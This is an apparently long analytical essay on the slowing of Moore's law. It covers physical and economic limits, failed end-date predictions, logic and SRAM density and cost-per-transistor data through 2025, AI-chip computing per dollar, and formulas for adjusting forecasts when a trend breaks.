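Since the end of Dennard scaling, heat has limited how many transistors can work at once and how fast. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015) describes this problem in phone chips, where the number of logic gates doubles with each node but the power budget stays the same. The energy per switch would have to halve with each node to keep every gate usable. *More Moore* set that as a target but noted that supply voltages were not falling fast enough.

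Lowering the voltage is the obvious way to save energy, because switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Today's chips use about 0.7 volts. At 0.2 volts, which Markov treats as roughly the minimum, each switch would take about a twelfth of the energy. But transistors run much slower at that voltage, and other researchers think practical circuits need at least 0.5 volts, which would save only about half the energy. Chipmakers have mostly spread work over slower cores, turned off idle sections and built specialised circuits that waste less energy on control instead.

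Unlike transistors, wires get worse as they shrink. The delay along a wire is proportional to its resistance times its capacitance. A thinner wire has more resistance, and wires packed closer together have more capacitance between them. Transistors caused most of the delay on a chip until about 2000, and wires have caused most of it since. In 1995, an Intel researcher warned that wiring would be the real limit on fast chips.

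Manufacturers responded by adding wiring layers, going from four similar ones in 2000 to as many as 16, with thick, fast wires for long distances and thin ones for short connections. Designers also break up long wires with repeaters, which are gates that only strengthen the signal. Markov reports that 50 to 80 percent of the gates in high-performance chips were repeaters. Density is therefore a less reliable measure of computing power, because many of the extra transistors only made up for slow wires.

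Wires also use a lot of energy. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule), roughly four times as much as a 16-bit arithmetic operation, according to estimates collected by Ho and colleagues. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

Stacking transistors in layers raises density without shrinking them. It also shortens some wires, but the speed benefit is modest. Markov uses a 1988 result by Fisher, which assumes that signals travel at a finite speed and processing units take up space. A calculation of T sequential steps then needs at least about T^(1/3) steps on a flat parallel machine and T^(1/4) on a three-dimensional one. For a trillion steps, these minimums are around 10,000 and 1,000, and reaching the lower one would take an unlimited number of layers. Stacking also makes heat harder to remove.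 If each layer needs a full set of processing steps, two layers halve the area per transistor but double the processing cost, so the cost per transistor stays the same. Density could keep doubling this way for years without any improvement in computing per dollar.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. This is because the laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit must go either to another part of the computer or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

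The Landauer limit applies to energy per operation, and chips are still far above it. Switching a logic gate takes somewhere between 10^−16 and 10^−13 joules, at least 35,000 times the minimum for one bit. The practical limit is much closer to current energy use, because a transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to store a bit reliably, an arithmetic operation involves many switches, and the wires between them have to be charged.

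Ho and colleagues combined these factors by giving each one a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation, and drawing thousands of random combinations. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times the work, so this corresponds to about 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, around 200 times as many as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. The energy efficiency of graphics chips has recently doubled every 2.7 years, and at that rate they would reach the central estimate in about 2044. One standard deviation in the estimate moves that date by about six years either way.

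An earlier paper, *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), estimated that the efficiency trend would reach the Landauer limit within 15 to 60 years, depending on the assumptions. The short end of that range assumes that every transistor discards a bit each time it switches and that efficiency keeps doubling every 1.57 years. Efficiency stopped doubling that fast around 2000. At the slower rate since then, a gap projected to close in under 18 years could take up to 30.

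The estimate by Ho and colleagues also implies a limit on computing per dollar. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the hardware became free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. Adding the 200-fold gain in efficiency would make it about 2,300 times cheaper, which is 11 doublings. A forecast of 20 more doublings of computing per dollar would therefore require cheaper electricity or a different kind of computer.

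That different computer might be reversible. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy use only for operations that lose information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any calculation can be done without losing any. Markov doubts that this will help conventional chips much, because 30 to 60 percent of their energy goes into wires and repeaters, which are already logically reversible. Gammaitoni (2011), in *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty*, proposed another way around the limit, accepting that a switch will sometimes be in the wrong state.

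### Bounds too distant to help

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd asked how fast any computer could be, whatever its design. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one distinguishable state to another, so a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd used E = mc² to calculate that a one-kilogram laptop whose entire mass had become usable energy could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

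Computers of the time performed about 10^10 operations per second, forty orders of magnitude, or about 133 doublings, below the limit. Lloyd wrote that Moore's law would take 250 years to close this gap, which means until about 2250. That estimate roughly fits the two-year doubling time in the preprint. The version published in *Nature*, quoted in Edge's *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (2001), gives a doubling time of 18 months, which would close the gap around 2200. An 18-month doubling therefore certainly can't continue past 2250, and probably can't continue past 2200.

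Lloyd's bound doesn't help determine whether the trend will last another ten years. A decade of doubling every 18 months covers two of the forty orders of magnitude, and the bound would still hold if progress stopped tomorrow. It applies to a machine that would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, while Moore's law concerns silicon chips that people can afford. Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that the trend would continue to the limit. Markov calls such results too loose to matter in practice, and contrasts them with the ten to twenty years then projected for Moore's law in the industry's own roadmap.

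### The rising cost of each doubling

Robert Colwell, who ran the microsystems office at the US defence research agency DARPA, thought that transistor scaling could end for financial reasons before it reached physical limits. In Scientific American's *End of Moore's Law*, he explains that a company like Intel spends billions on a new process because it expects to earn billions more from it. If it begins to doubt those profits, it may not invest. The firms that make the production equipment would then lose a major customer and stop investing too, leaving other chipmakers without the tools to continue.

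The best measurement of rising costs concerns research, not factories. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They used a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, which is a doubling every two years. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of each firm's spending was on semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives an "effective" number of researchers, meaning how many skilled people the money could have hired.

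That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. Counting only the most relevant spending gives a factor of 8, and a broader count gives 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but Intel did 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects the growth of one company. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge they may have missed some early research, which would make the decline look too steep. But they also assumed that Moore's law hadn't slowed, and any slowdown would make the decline steeper.

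Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the comparison is odd. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density, and it's hardly surprising that this takes more people than the first doubling did. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, and Bloom and colleagues concede that their title might better have asked whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. But forecasts based on Moore's law depend on exponential growth, so the comparison is still relevant to them.

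The figures suggest that if research budgets stopped growing, Moore's law would slow gradually, even without a physical barrier. If research productivity kept falling by 6.8 percent a year, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to four in about a decade. If productivity instead falls because each increase in density makes the next one harder, its decline would slow, and the doubling time would take about fifteen years to reach four.

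### How the predicted dates turned out

Heat and tunnelling ended the growth of clock speeds in about 2004, as some engineers had expected in the 1990s, but some warnings from that decade were wrong about transistor counts. Around 1997, some in the industry thought that transistors would hold only a few electrons within 15 to 20 years, and that progress might stagnate sometime between 2010 and 2020. The physics paper *NMR Quantum Computation*, from 2000, repeats an estimate that silicon would reach its ultimate limits by about 2012. That was too early, since Intel introduced its 14 nm node in 2014.

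In 2005 Moore gave the trend another 10 to 20 years, and in 2012 the physicist Michio Kaku gave it at most 10. 3D InCites quotes Kaku's reasons as "heat and leakage", though FinFETs were dealing with the leakage at the time. In 2013 Colwell chose 7 nm, in 2020, as the last node for planning purposes, but he expected the industry to continue to 5 nm, which would move the end to 2022.

Colwell was wrong about the last node, because a "3 nm" node followed. If Moore's law ends when transistors stop getting cheaper at the old rate, his date looks too late, because Intel's figures show that slowdown in the decade before he spoke.

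The final international roadmap, published in July 2016, predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) reports that smaller silicon transistors would no longer be economical to make after that date. The previous edition, published two years earlier, had predicted that shrinking would continue for about another decade. The new edition did not predict an end to rising density, and Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) adds that manufacturers would probably stack transistors vertically.

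This prediction was the most useful of them because it separated size from density. It was also fairly accurate about size. In the 2022 roadmap, the gate pitch projected for 2037 was only a fifth smaller than the current one, so shrinking had slowed drastically but had not stopped.

Optimists also made wrong predictions. Markov recalls that the industry once expected 10 GHz processors at the 45 nm node, but actual chips ran at 3 to 4 GHz. In 2008 Pat Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, predicted that Moore's law would continue through 2029. If that meant computing per dollar doubling every 18 months, the US price index suggests the trend had already broken. In *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, Zhang (2022) repeats a joke that the number of people who doubt the law doubles every two years, and cautiously bets on another 20 years of progress at a gradually falling rate.

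### A distribution of end dates

Given this record, no one knew enough to give a single end date. In about 2008 the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, built a web model, The Uncertain Future, to let users enter the full range of their uncertainty and see what it implied about when human-level AI would arrive. Its designers complained in *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* that most futurism tells one specific story.

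One question was when Moore's law would level off if no major disruption, such as a nuclear war, came first. Moore's law here meant the computing power that a given sum buys. Users saw a graph of past data and entered the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their probability distribution. They could also load the designers' interpretation of a published view, such as Gelsinger's, in which the trend continued through 2029, or Moore's, in which it flattened around 2015 to 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected new technologies to keep costs falling for at least a century. The page also included Ilkka Tuomi's argument that demand for faster chips would run out.

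A probability distribution over when the trend will end can change the predicted date. Suppose a calculation with one fixed trend predicts that a technology will arrive in 2025, but a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the trend will level off before then. The chance that hardware growth at the old rate will deliver the technology by 2025 is then at most 40 percent, even if the estimate of the hardware it requires is exactly right. So 2025 can't be the forecaster's median date.

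The failed warnings should have shifted that distribution only slightly. Any trend that is still going has outlived every prediction of its end, so in 2017 the list of failed warnings would have looked much the same whether the trend had two years left or thirty. Lloyd took the failures as a sign of how inventive people are, telling Johnson (2000) that "Moore's law is a law of human ingenuity rather than of nature." His view has some support, since engineers did get past the limits of flat transistors and 193 nm light.

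The warnings were also about different obstacles. Getting past the resolution limit of one laser is little evidence that anyone can make a wire with less capacitance, or that a $14 billion factory will pay for itself. Colwell thought past successes gave people "false confidence", and the research figures support this, because each doubling took more effort than the one before.

Even without considering physics or economics, a forecaster in 2017 should have allowed for a break in the trend. Laplace's rule of succession uses only the length of a run to estimate the chance that it will continue. For a trend that had held for 52 years, from 1965 to 2017, it gives about a 16 percent chance of a break within the next ten. The forecaster also knew that the leading chipmaker was two years behind schedule and that the industry had projected in its own roadmap that transistors would stop shrinking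 by 2021. These were good reasons to put the chance much higher.

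## What density, cost and computing per dollar have done since 2017

Transistor density kept rising after 2017, but it now takes more than twice as long to double. The slowdown first became obvious at Intel, which had led the industry. The cost of a transistor has fallen little or not at all in recent years, while the computing that a dollar buys on an AI chip has continued to double in less than two years.

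### Intel's delay and its defence

On Intel's earnings call in July 2015, Brian Krzanich, its chief executive at the time, told investors that "our cadence today is closer to 2.5 years than two". The first 10 nm chip, once expected as early as 2015, was now due in the second half of 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips*. Krzanich attributed the delay partly to the difficulty of printing finer features. Intel would fill the gap with a third generation of processors on its 14 nm process. By March 2017 it seemed to be planning a fourth, and Feldman (2017) declared the two-year cycle over, though he expected transistors to keep shrinking, but more slowly.

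Intel answered its critics at an event later that month. Mistry (2017), in *10 nm technology leadership*, argued that a longer wait between nodes did no harm if each node brought a larger improvement. The 10 nm process would fit 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, 2.7 times as many as the 14 nm process. EEJournal (2017) reports that Intel expected its next three nodes to arrive three years apart. If each had raised density 2.7 times, density would have doubled every 2.1 years. TOP500 objected that Intel had stopped promising a doubling every two years and now promised only an improvement with each node, however long that took.

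Intel's arithmetic was right, but it depended on the delivery date. The 14 nm process arrived in the third quarter of 2014, and a 2.7-fold increase in density is 1.43 doublings, so a 10 nm process in late 2017 would have meant a doubling about every 2.2 years. Intel shipped a few 10 nm processors in 2018 but did not make them in volume until 2019, which works out at 3.5 years per doubling.

The computer architect John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University, was closer. *Moore's Law's End Reboots Industry* (Merritt, 2017) quotes him in June 2017 as saying that density was "doubling about every four years".

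The bigger step also helped cause the delay. TechPowerUp's *Intel's CEO Blames 10 nm Delay on being "Too Aggressive"* reports that Bob Swan, who succeeded Krzanich, blamed Intel's overambitious density target. Mistry's slides show that ordinary shrinking reduced the area of a logic circuit to about 0.53 times its previous size, and that two layout changes brought this down to 0.37. Engineers put the electrical contact on top of the working part of the gate instead of beside it, and they separated neighbouring circuits with one dummy gate instead of two. Each of these changes can be made only once, like the gains from "cleverness" that Moore in 1975 expected to run out.

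### How density is measured

Intel's 100.8 million is a calculated figure. Dividing the number of transistors on a real chip by its area gives a poor measure of the process, because the answer depends on how much memory the designers included and how fast they wanted the chip to run. Mark Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, wanted manufacturers to publish a figure based on two standard circuits. Pell, in *Intel on Moore's Law*, reprints the formula:

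density = 0.6 × (4 / area of a NAND gate) + 0.4 × (F / area of a flip-flop)

A NAND gate is a simple logic circuit with four transistors. A flip-flop is a larger circuit that stores one bit between steps, and F is the number of transistors in it. The weights reflect the mix of small and large circuits in a typical design.

These circuits sit in rows, so their area depends on the height of a row and on the gate pitch. Angstronomics, a publication that analyses chip manufacturing, assumes that a NAND gate is three gate pitches wide and a 32-transistor flip-flop is 19. On Intel's 10 nm process a row is 272 nm high and the gate pitch is 54 nm. The NAND gate therefore covers 0.0441 square micrometres and the flip-flop covers 0.279:

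0.6 × 4/0.0441 + 0.4 × 32/0.279 ≈ 100 transistors per square micrometre

That is 100 million transistors per square millimetre, very close to Intel's number. SemiWiki's *Leading Edge Logic* (2018) counts 36 transistors in the flip-flop, which would raise the result by about 6 percent if the width stayed the same.

Marketing figures can be much less accurate. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, advertised its 5 nm process as about 1.8 times as dense as its 7 nm process. Analysts multiplied the 7 nm density by 1.8 and got 171 million transistors per square millimetre. Angstronomics measured the circuits in an Apple phone chip from electron microscope images and got 137.6 million, only 1.52 times the 7 nm density. TSMC had based its claim on how small it could make one particular processor core, and designers can make a core smaller by accepting a lower speed.

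The formula also describes the densest circuits a process offers, which many fast chips do not use. TSMC's high-performance 5 nm circuits reach only about 92 million transistors per square millimetre, which Angstronomics says is close to the average for Nvidia's H100.

Node names no longer track density reliably. Under the old convention, the number in each new name was about 0.7 times the previous one, and density doubled. By that convention, going from "5 nm" to "3 nm" should have made chips 2.8 times as dense, but TSMC's logic became only about 1.6 times as dense. Intel's Mark Bohr complained in 2017 that some companies moved to a new node name with little or no gain in density. In 2021 Intel renamed its delayed 7 nm process "Intel 4".

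### Logic density from 2014 to 2026

By 2026 TSMC was making chips in high volume on its "2 nm" process, N2, and Intel had begun manufacturing on its competing process, 18A, according to TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gives the higher of two sets of density estimates for these processes, which comes from TechInsights. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025) gives the lower set.

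| Process | Volume production | Logic density (million transistors per mm²) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 45 nm | 2007 | 3.3 | Mistry |
| Intel 14 nm | 2014 | 37.5 | Mistry |
| TSMC N7 ("7 nm") | 2018 | 90.6 | Angstronomics |
| Intel 10 nm | 2019 | 100.8 | Mistry |
| TSMC N5 ("5 nm") | 2020 | 137.6 | Angstronomics |
| TSMC N3E ("3 nm") | 2023 | about 215 | Angstronomics |
| Intel 4 | 2023 | 122.8 (fast circuits only) | Angstronomics |
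| Intel 18A | 2025 | 184 or 238 | TrendForce; Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC N2 ("2 nm") | late 2025 | 236 or 313 | TrendForce; Tom's Hardware |

The lower figure for N2 fits the rest of the table better. TrendForce gives the row height and gate pitch of a rival Japanese process as 138 and 45, apparently in nanometres. With these values and the Angstronomics assumptions, Bohr's formula gives 237.3 million, exactly the density reported for that process. The lower estimates therefore seem to use the same method as the figures for N7, N5 and N3E. They also agree better with the 15 percent gain over N3 that Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* cites, whereas the higher figure would make N2 nearly 50 percent denser than N3E.

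The doubling time is the number of years between two processes divided by the number of times density doubled. From Intel's 45 nm process in late 2007 to its 14 nm process in 2014, it was 6.75 / log2(37.5/3.3), or 1.9 years. From N7 in spring 2018 to N2 in late 2025, it was 7.5 / log2(236/90.6), or 5.4 years. With the higher density estimate for N2, it was 4.2 years. From Intel's 14 nm process to its 18A process, it was between 4.2 and 4.9 years.

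If density had kept doubling every two years from 2014, the best process at the end of 2025 would have had about 1,850 million transistors per square millimetre. The best actual process had between an eighth and a sixth of that.

The changes from one process to the next suggest that the slowdown is still getting worse. TSMC's density doubled every 3.3 years from N7 to N5 and every 5.4 years from N5 to N3E. It rose by 10 percent in the two years from N3E to N2, on the lower estimate, and at that rate a doubling would take about 15 years. But N2 is TSMC's first process with the gate on all sides of the channel, and Angstronomics describes it as a cautious first attempt. TSMC's first FinFET process also brought little extra density, and larger gains followed.

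Wiring explains part of the slowdown. Between N7 and N5, TSMC reduced the spacing of the lowest layer of wires by 30 percent, but row height fell by only 12.5 percent. The new rows had to hold an extra wire, and TSMC's method of separating neighbouring circuits needed more connections to the power supply. The gate pitch fell from 57 nm to 51 nm. Angstronomics finds that it is now "barely shrinking at all", so most further gains must come from changing the layout.

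### On-chip memory

Processors keep data they are about to use in SRAM, a fast memory built from the same transistors as the logic, usually six per bit. Bohr's formula leaves SRAM out, and he recommended reporting it separately because the amount varies so much between chips. SRAM has shrunk much less than logic. Intel's 10 nm process, for example, shrank a logic circuit to 0.37 times its previous area but a memory cell only to about 0.6 times.

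This probably explains why the doubling time from Intel's figures in Flamm, 2.9 years for 2002 to 2012, is so much longer than the 1.9 years calculated above. Another of Mistry's slides follows a complete microprocessor, including its memory and external connections, from 45 nm to 10 nm. At each of the first two steps, the chip's area shrinks by 38 percent, the same reduction that puzzled Flamm. By 10 nm, the logic is 31 times as dense as at 45 nm, but the whole chip is only 13 times smaller.

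Memory then almost stopped shrinking. TechInsights' *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* reported that TSMC expected its 3 nm process to improve logic density by 1.6 times but memory density by less than 1.3. Lammers gives 38.1 megabits per square millimetre for TSMC's N2, against 32 for the N5 generation, a gain of 19 percent in about five and a half years. At this rate, density would take more than 20 years to double. Or-Bach slightly overstates the slowdown by writing that memory cells stopped shrinking at 5 nm. Intel has not clearly done better. PhoneArena's *Intel and TSMC's latest advanced nodes compete* gives Intel's 18A the same memory density as N2, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* gives it a lower one.

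For a real chip, the two trends have to be combined. Angstronomics describes TSMC's rough guide as 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits, which handle continuous signals and hardly shrink. Suppose a designer moves a chip with these proportions from N5 to N2, and the analog part does not shrink at all. On the lower estimate for N2, the new area is

0.5/1.72 + 0.3/1.19 + 0.2 = 0.74

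of the old, so average density rises by only 35 percent. At that rate the density of the whole chip would double in about 13 years. The higher estimate for N2 makes it about 10.

Designers have partly avoided the problem by making memory separately. The chipmaker AMD, for example, bonds an extra layer of memory onto some of its processors. This puts more memory close to the logic but doesn't make the memory cells smaller.

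### The dispute over cost per transistor

A post carried by Design & Reuse (2014) argued that 28 nm, which had entered mass production about two years earlier, was the last node of Moore's law because manufacturers would keep making transistors smaller but not cheaper. The post came from MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacking chips as an alternative to shrinking them. In *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm*, a post on the company's blog, Sekar (2016) cited a cost table from the consultancy IBS as confirmation.

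The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Flamm lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, some of the largest buyers of chips, as firms that publicly complained that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm generation and waited five years for the next one. A marketing director at Samsung, a chip manufacturer, said that its 14 nm process had raised the cost per transistor. In December 2023, according to Or-Bach, Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference that transistor cost had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Shah's graph shows the cost of 100 million gates as flat or rising since 2012.

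Intel was the main dissenter. In Mistry's slides, cost per transistor falls at its traditional rate through 10 nm and on to 7 nm, but EEJournal noted that the vertical axes of Intel's graphs had no scale. Flamm compared a cost chart that Intel showed investors in 2012 with the one from 2015. Between the 90 nm and 22 nm nodes, a span of eight years, cost per transistor fell by a factor of 8.9 in the first chart and 3.8 in the second, giving halving times of 2.6 and 4.3 years. The decline slowed after 2007 in the 2012 chart but was fastest at the newest nodes in the 2015 chart. Flamm suspects that Intel had redefined transistor area to exclude the extra space real designs need for wiring.

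Estimates of transistor costs differ partly because they include different expenses. A company that outsources its chip manufacturing must pay to design each chip and make its masks, and these fixed costs grew rapidly. Flamm thinks the charts showing rising costs probably included them, while charts of manufacturers' processing costs did not. Intel could spread fixed costs over enormous sales, so its transistors may have become cheaper while those of smaller firms did not.

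Reported wafer prices allow a rough check. TechSpot puts a 28 nm wafer at roughly $3,000 in 2014 and cites an IBS estimate that a 2 nm wafer costs twice as much as a 5 nm one. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives $18,000 to $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and about $30,000 for a 2 nm one, although PhoneArena reports $22,000 to $24,000 for 2 nm. A 300-millimetre wafer covers about 70,700 square millimetres. The table assumes that the whole wafer holds working logic at the densities given earlier, and that the density of 28 nm fell between those of Intel's 32 nm and 22 nm processes.

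| Process | Price of a wafer | Transistors per wafer | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | about $3,000 | 0.5–1.1 trillion | $2.80–5.70 |
| 5 nm | about $15,000 | 9.7 trillion | $1.50 |
| 3 nm | $18,000–20,000 | 15 trillion | $1.20–1.30 |
| 2 nm | $22,000–30,000 | 17–22 trillion | $1.00–1.80 |

On these figures, the cost of a logic transistor fell by a factor of roughly two to four between the 28 nm and 5 nm generations, far more slowly than under the old trend. From 5 nm to 2 nm, the change in cost is somewhere between a fall of a third and a rise of a fifth.

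Cost per transistor does worse for a chip with memory and analog circuits. In the example above, a 2 nm wafer holds only 35 to 50 percent more transistors than a 5 nm wafer but costs 50 to 100 percent more, so cost per transistor would have stayed about the same or risen by as much as half. Adjusting for general inflation would improve these results somewhat. However, reported wafer prices are mostly rumours, and no public series tracks cost per transistor reliably.

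### Computing per dollar and per watt on AI chips

Computing per dollar has kept rising on AI chips, even if transistors have hardly become cheaper. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divided the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years).

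Twelve quarters is a short record, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. Most of the improvement comes from replacing old designs with new ones, because existing chips do not get much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

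A comparison over a longer period gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which was shipping in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, in constant dollars, but has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, doubling every 1.7 years.

Nvidia's specifications show roughly where the factor of 200 came from. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon. The GB300 has 208 billion on two joined chips with a total area of about 1,600 square millimetres.

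| Source of the gain, P100 to GB300 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Transistor density | about 5 |
| More silicon per processor | about 2.6 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | about 1.5 |
| Specialised circuits and faster clocks | about 10 |
| All together | about 200 |

The specialised circuits, which the P100 lacked, are called tensor cores. They multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which is most of the work in a neural network, and use less of the chip to fetch and schedule individual instructions.

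The entry for 4-bit arithmetic looks small because Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying the number of operations per second by the number of bits in each, so four 4-bit operations count the same as one 16-bit operation. The GB300 can do about six times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but by this measure the gain is only 1.5 times. Users get the full sixfold gain if their programs work just as well with 4-bit numbers, and no gain if they need 16 bits. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* found that the 16-bit performance of AI hardware grew by 36 percent a year.

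Cheaper transistors contributed little. The GB300 has 13.6 times as many transistors as the P100 for 5.5 times the price, so a buyer gets about 2.5 times as many per dollar, a doubling time of about seven years. The remaining factor of 15 comes from getting more computing out of each transistor. The prices include Nvidia's profit and the expensive memory stacked beside the processor. If Nvidia's margins rose, as seems likely given the demand for AI chips, its manufacturing cost per transistor fell faster than the price per transistor.

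Profit margins also affect comparisons between companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google designs the TPU for its own use, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price Nvidia's customers pay includes Nvidia's margin. All these figures describe peak performance, and real programs get less, often because data cannot reach the processor fast enough.

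Computing per watt has improved at about the same rate as computing per dollar. The less powerful version of the P100 draws 250 watts and the GB300 draws up to 1,400, so power rose 5.6-fold while performance rose 200-fold. Computing per watt therefore rose about 36-fold, also doubling every 1.7 years. Part of that gain comes from tensor cores and 4-bit numbers, so Ho and colleagues' doubling time of 2.7 years is probably a better guide to graphics chips in general.

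Better transistors alone would have given much less. Mistry's slides show Intel's 10 nm process using 0.55 times the power of the 14 nm process at the same speed. Intel took five years to make that improvement, and at that rate power halves in nearly six years. Since density rose 2.7 times, a chip with every transistor in use would have produced about 1.5 times as much heat per square millimetre.

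### Which trends broke

In a full breakdown, a quantity stops improving. In a partial breakdown, it keeps improving exponentially but with a longer doubling time.

| Quantity | Earlier doubling or halving time | Recent doubling or halving time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic density | 1.9 years (2007–2014) | 4.2 to 5.4 years (2018–2025) | Partial breakdown |
| SRAM density | about 7 years (Intel, 2014–2019) | over 20 years (TSMC, 2020–2025) | Close to a full breakdown |
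| Cost per transistor | 2.6 to 4.3 years (Intel, 2004–2012) | no clear fall since 2020 | Probably a full breakdown |
| Computing per dollar, AI chips | no comparable series | 1.7 years (2016–2025) | No break |
| Computing per watt, AI chips | no comparable series | 1.7 to 2.7 years | No break |

None of these trends changed abruptly in 2017. Logic density was already behind schedule by then, because Intel's 10 nm process, due in 2016, was late. The decline in cost per transistor began to slow between 2007 and 2012, depending on whose figures are right, and may not have stopped until about 2020. SRAM scaling nearly stopped at about the same time.

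The conclusion about computing per dollar matters most for AI forecasts but is also the least certain. Chip designers can introduce tensor cores only once, and they cannot make number formats much narrower than 4 bits. Without the gains from specialised circuits and 4-bit arithmetic, computing per dollar in the P100 comparison would have doubled about every seven years.

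## Full breakdown, partial breakdown and levelling off

Some of these breaks would only delay a forecast, while others would leave it without a date. This depends on how many more doublings the forecast needed when the trend changed, and on whether growth continued afterwards. The simplest case is a forecast with one driver, where only one growing quantity brings the requirement nearer.

### The corrected dates

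Let T be the date from the basic formula, d the doubling time it assumes, and b the break year (the last year in which the trend holds). If T comes before b, the break makes no difference. Otherwise, (T − b)/d doublings remain in year b.

In a full breakdown, those doublings never happen, so the forecast has no date unless capacity had already reached R.

In a partial breakdown, the doublings still happen, but each takes d′ years instead of d:

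T′ = b + (d′/d) × (T − b)

The delay is (d′/d − 1) × (T − b), so it grows with the interval between the break and the original date. If the doubling time doubles, the delay equals that interval, so a forecast due thirty years after the break slips by thirty years.

When a trend levels off, capacity approaches a ceiling, L, and a date exists only if L is above R. How late that date is depends on the shape of the curve. In a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. This gives

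T′ = T + d × log2(L/(L − R))

The delay is one doubling time if the ceiling is twice the requirement, and less than a sixth of a doubling time if the ceiling is ten times the requirement. Long delays occur only when the ceiling is barely above the requirement, so under a logistic curve most forecasts come true either nearly on time or not at all.

Other S-curves slow down much earlier. Suppose that after year b the growth rate shrinks by the same percentage every year, in proportion to e^(−(t − b)/s), where s is a number of years. This is a Gompertz curve. Capacity can then double at most s/d more times, and the date is

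T′ = b − s × ln(1 − (T − b)/s)

which exists only if s is greater than T − b.

The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, in which capacity must grow a thousandfold from 2005 and doubles every two years. The breaks come after 2015, when about five doublings remain.

| What happens to the trend | Corrected date |
|---|---|
| It holds throughout | 2025 |
| It stops after 2015 | None: capacity stays at 3 percent of R |
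| Doubling time rises to 4 years after 2015 | 2035 |
| Doubling time rises to 10 years after 2015 | 2065 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling at 10 times R | 2025 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling at 2 times R | 2027 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling at 1.1 times R | 2032 |
| Gompertz curve from 2015, ceiling at 2 times R | 2036 |
| Any ceiling below R | None |

A forecaster who knew that the ceiling was exactly twice the requirement could still get the date wrong by nine years, because the logistic and Gompertz curves approach the ceiling at different speeds.

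### Why early data don't show a ceiling

The past record of a trend says very little about where its ceiling is. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, start from the equation of the logistic curve:

dC/dt = k × C × (1 − C/L)

Here k = ln 2 / d is the initial growth rate. When C is far below L, the term in brackets is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. Seven doublings below the ceiling, C/L is 1/128, so growth is only 0.8 percent slower than exponential, and a doubling that used to take two years would take about six days longer. This change is too small to see in real data, because the yearly shocks that Farmer and Lafond measured in the cost of transistors are about 60 times as large as a 0.8 percent change in its rate of decline.

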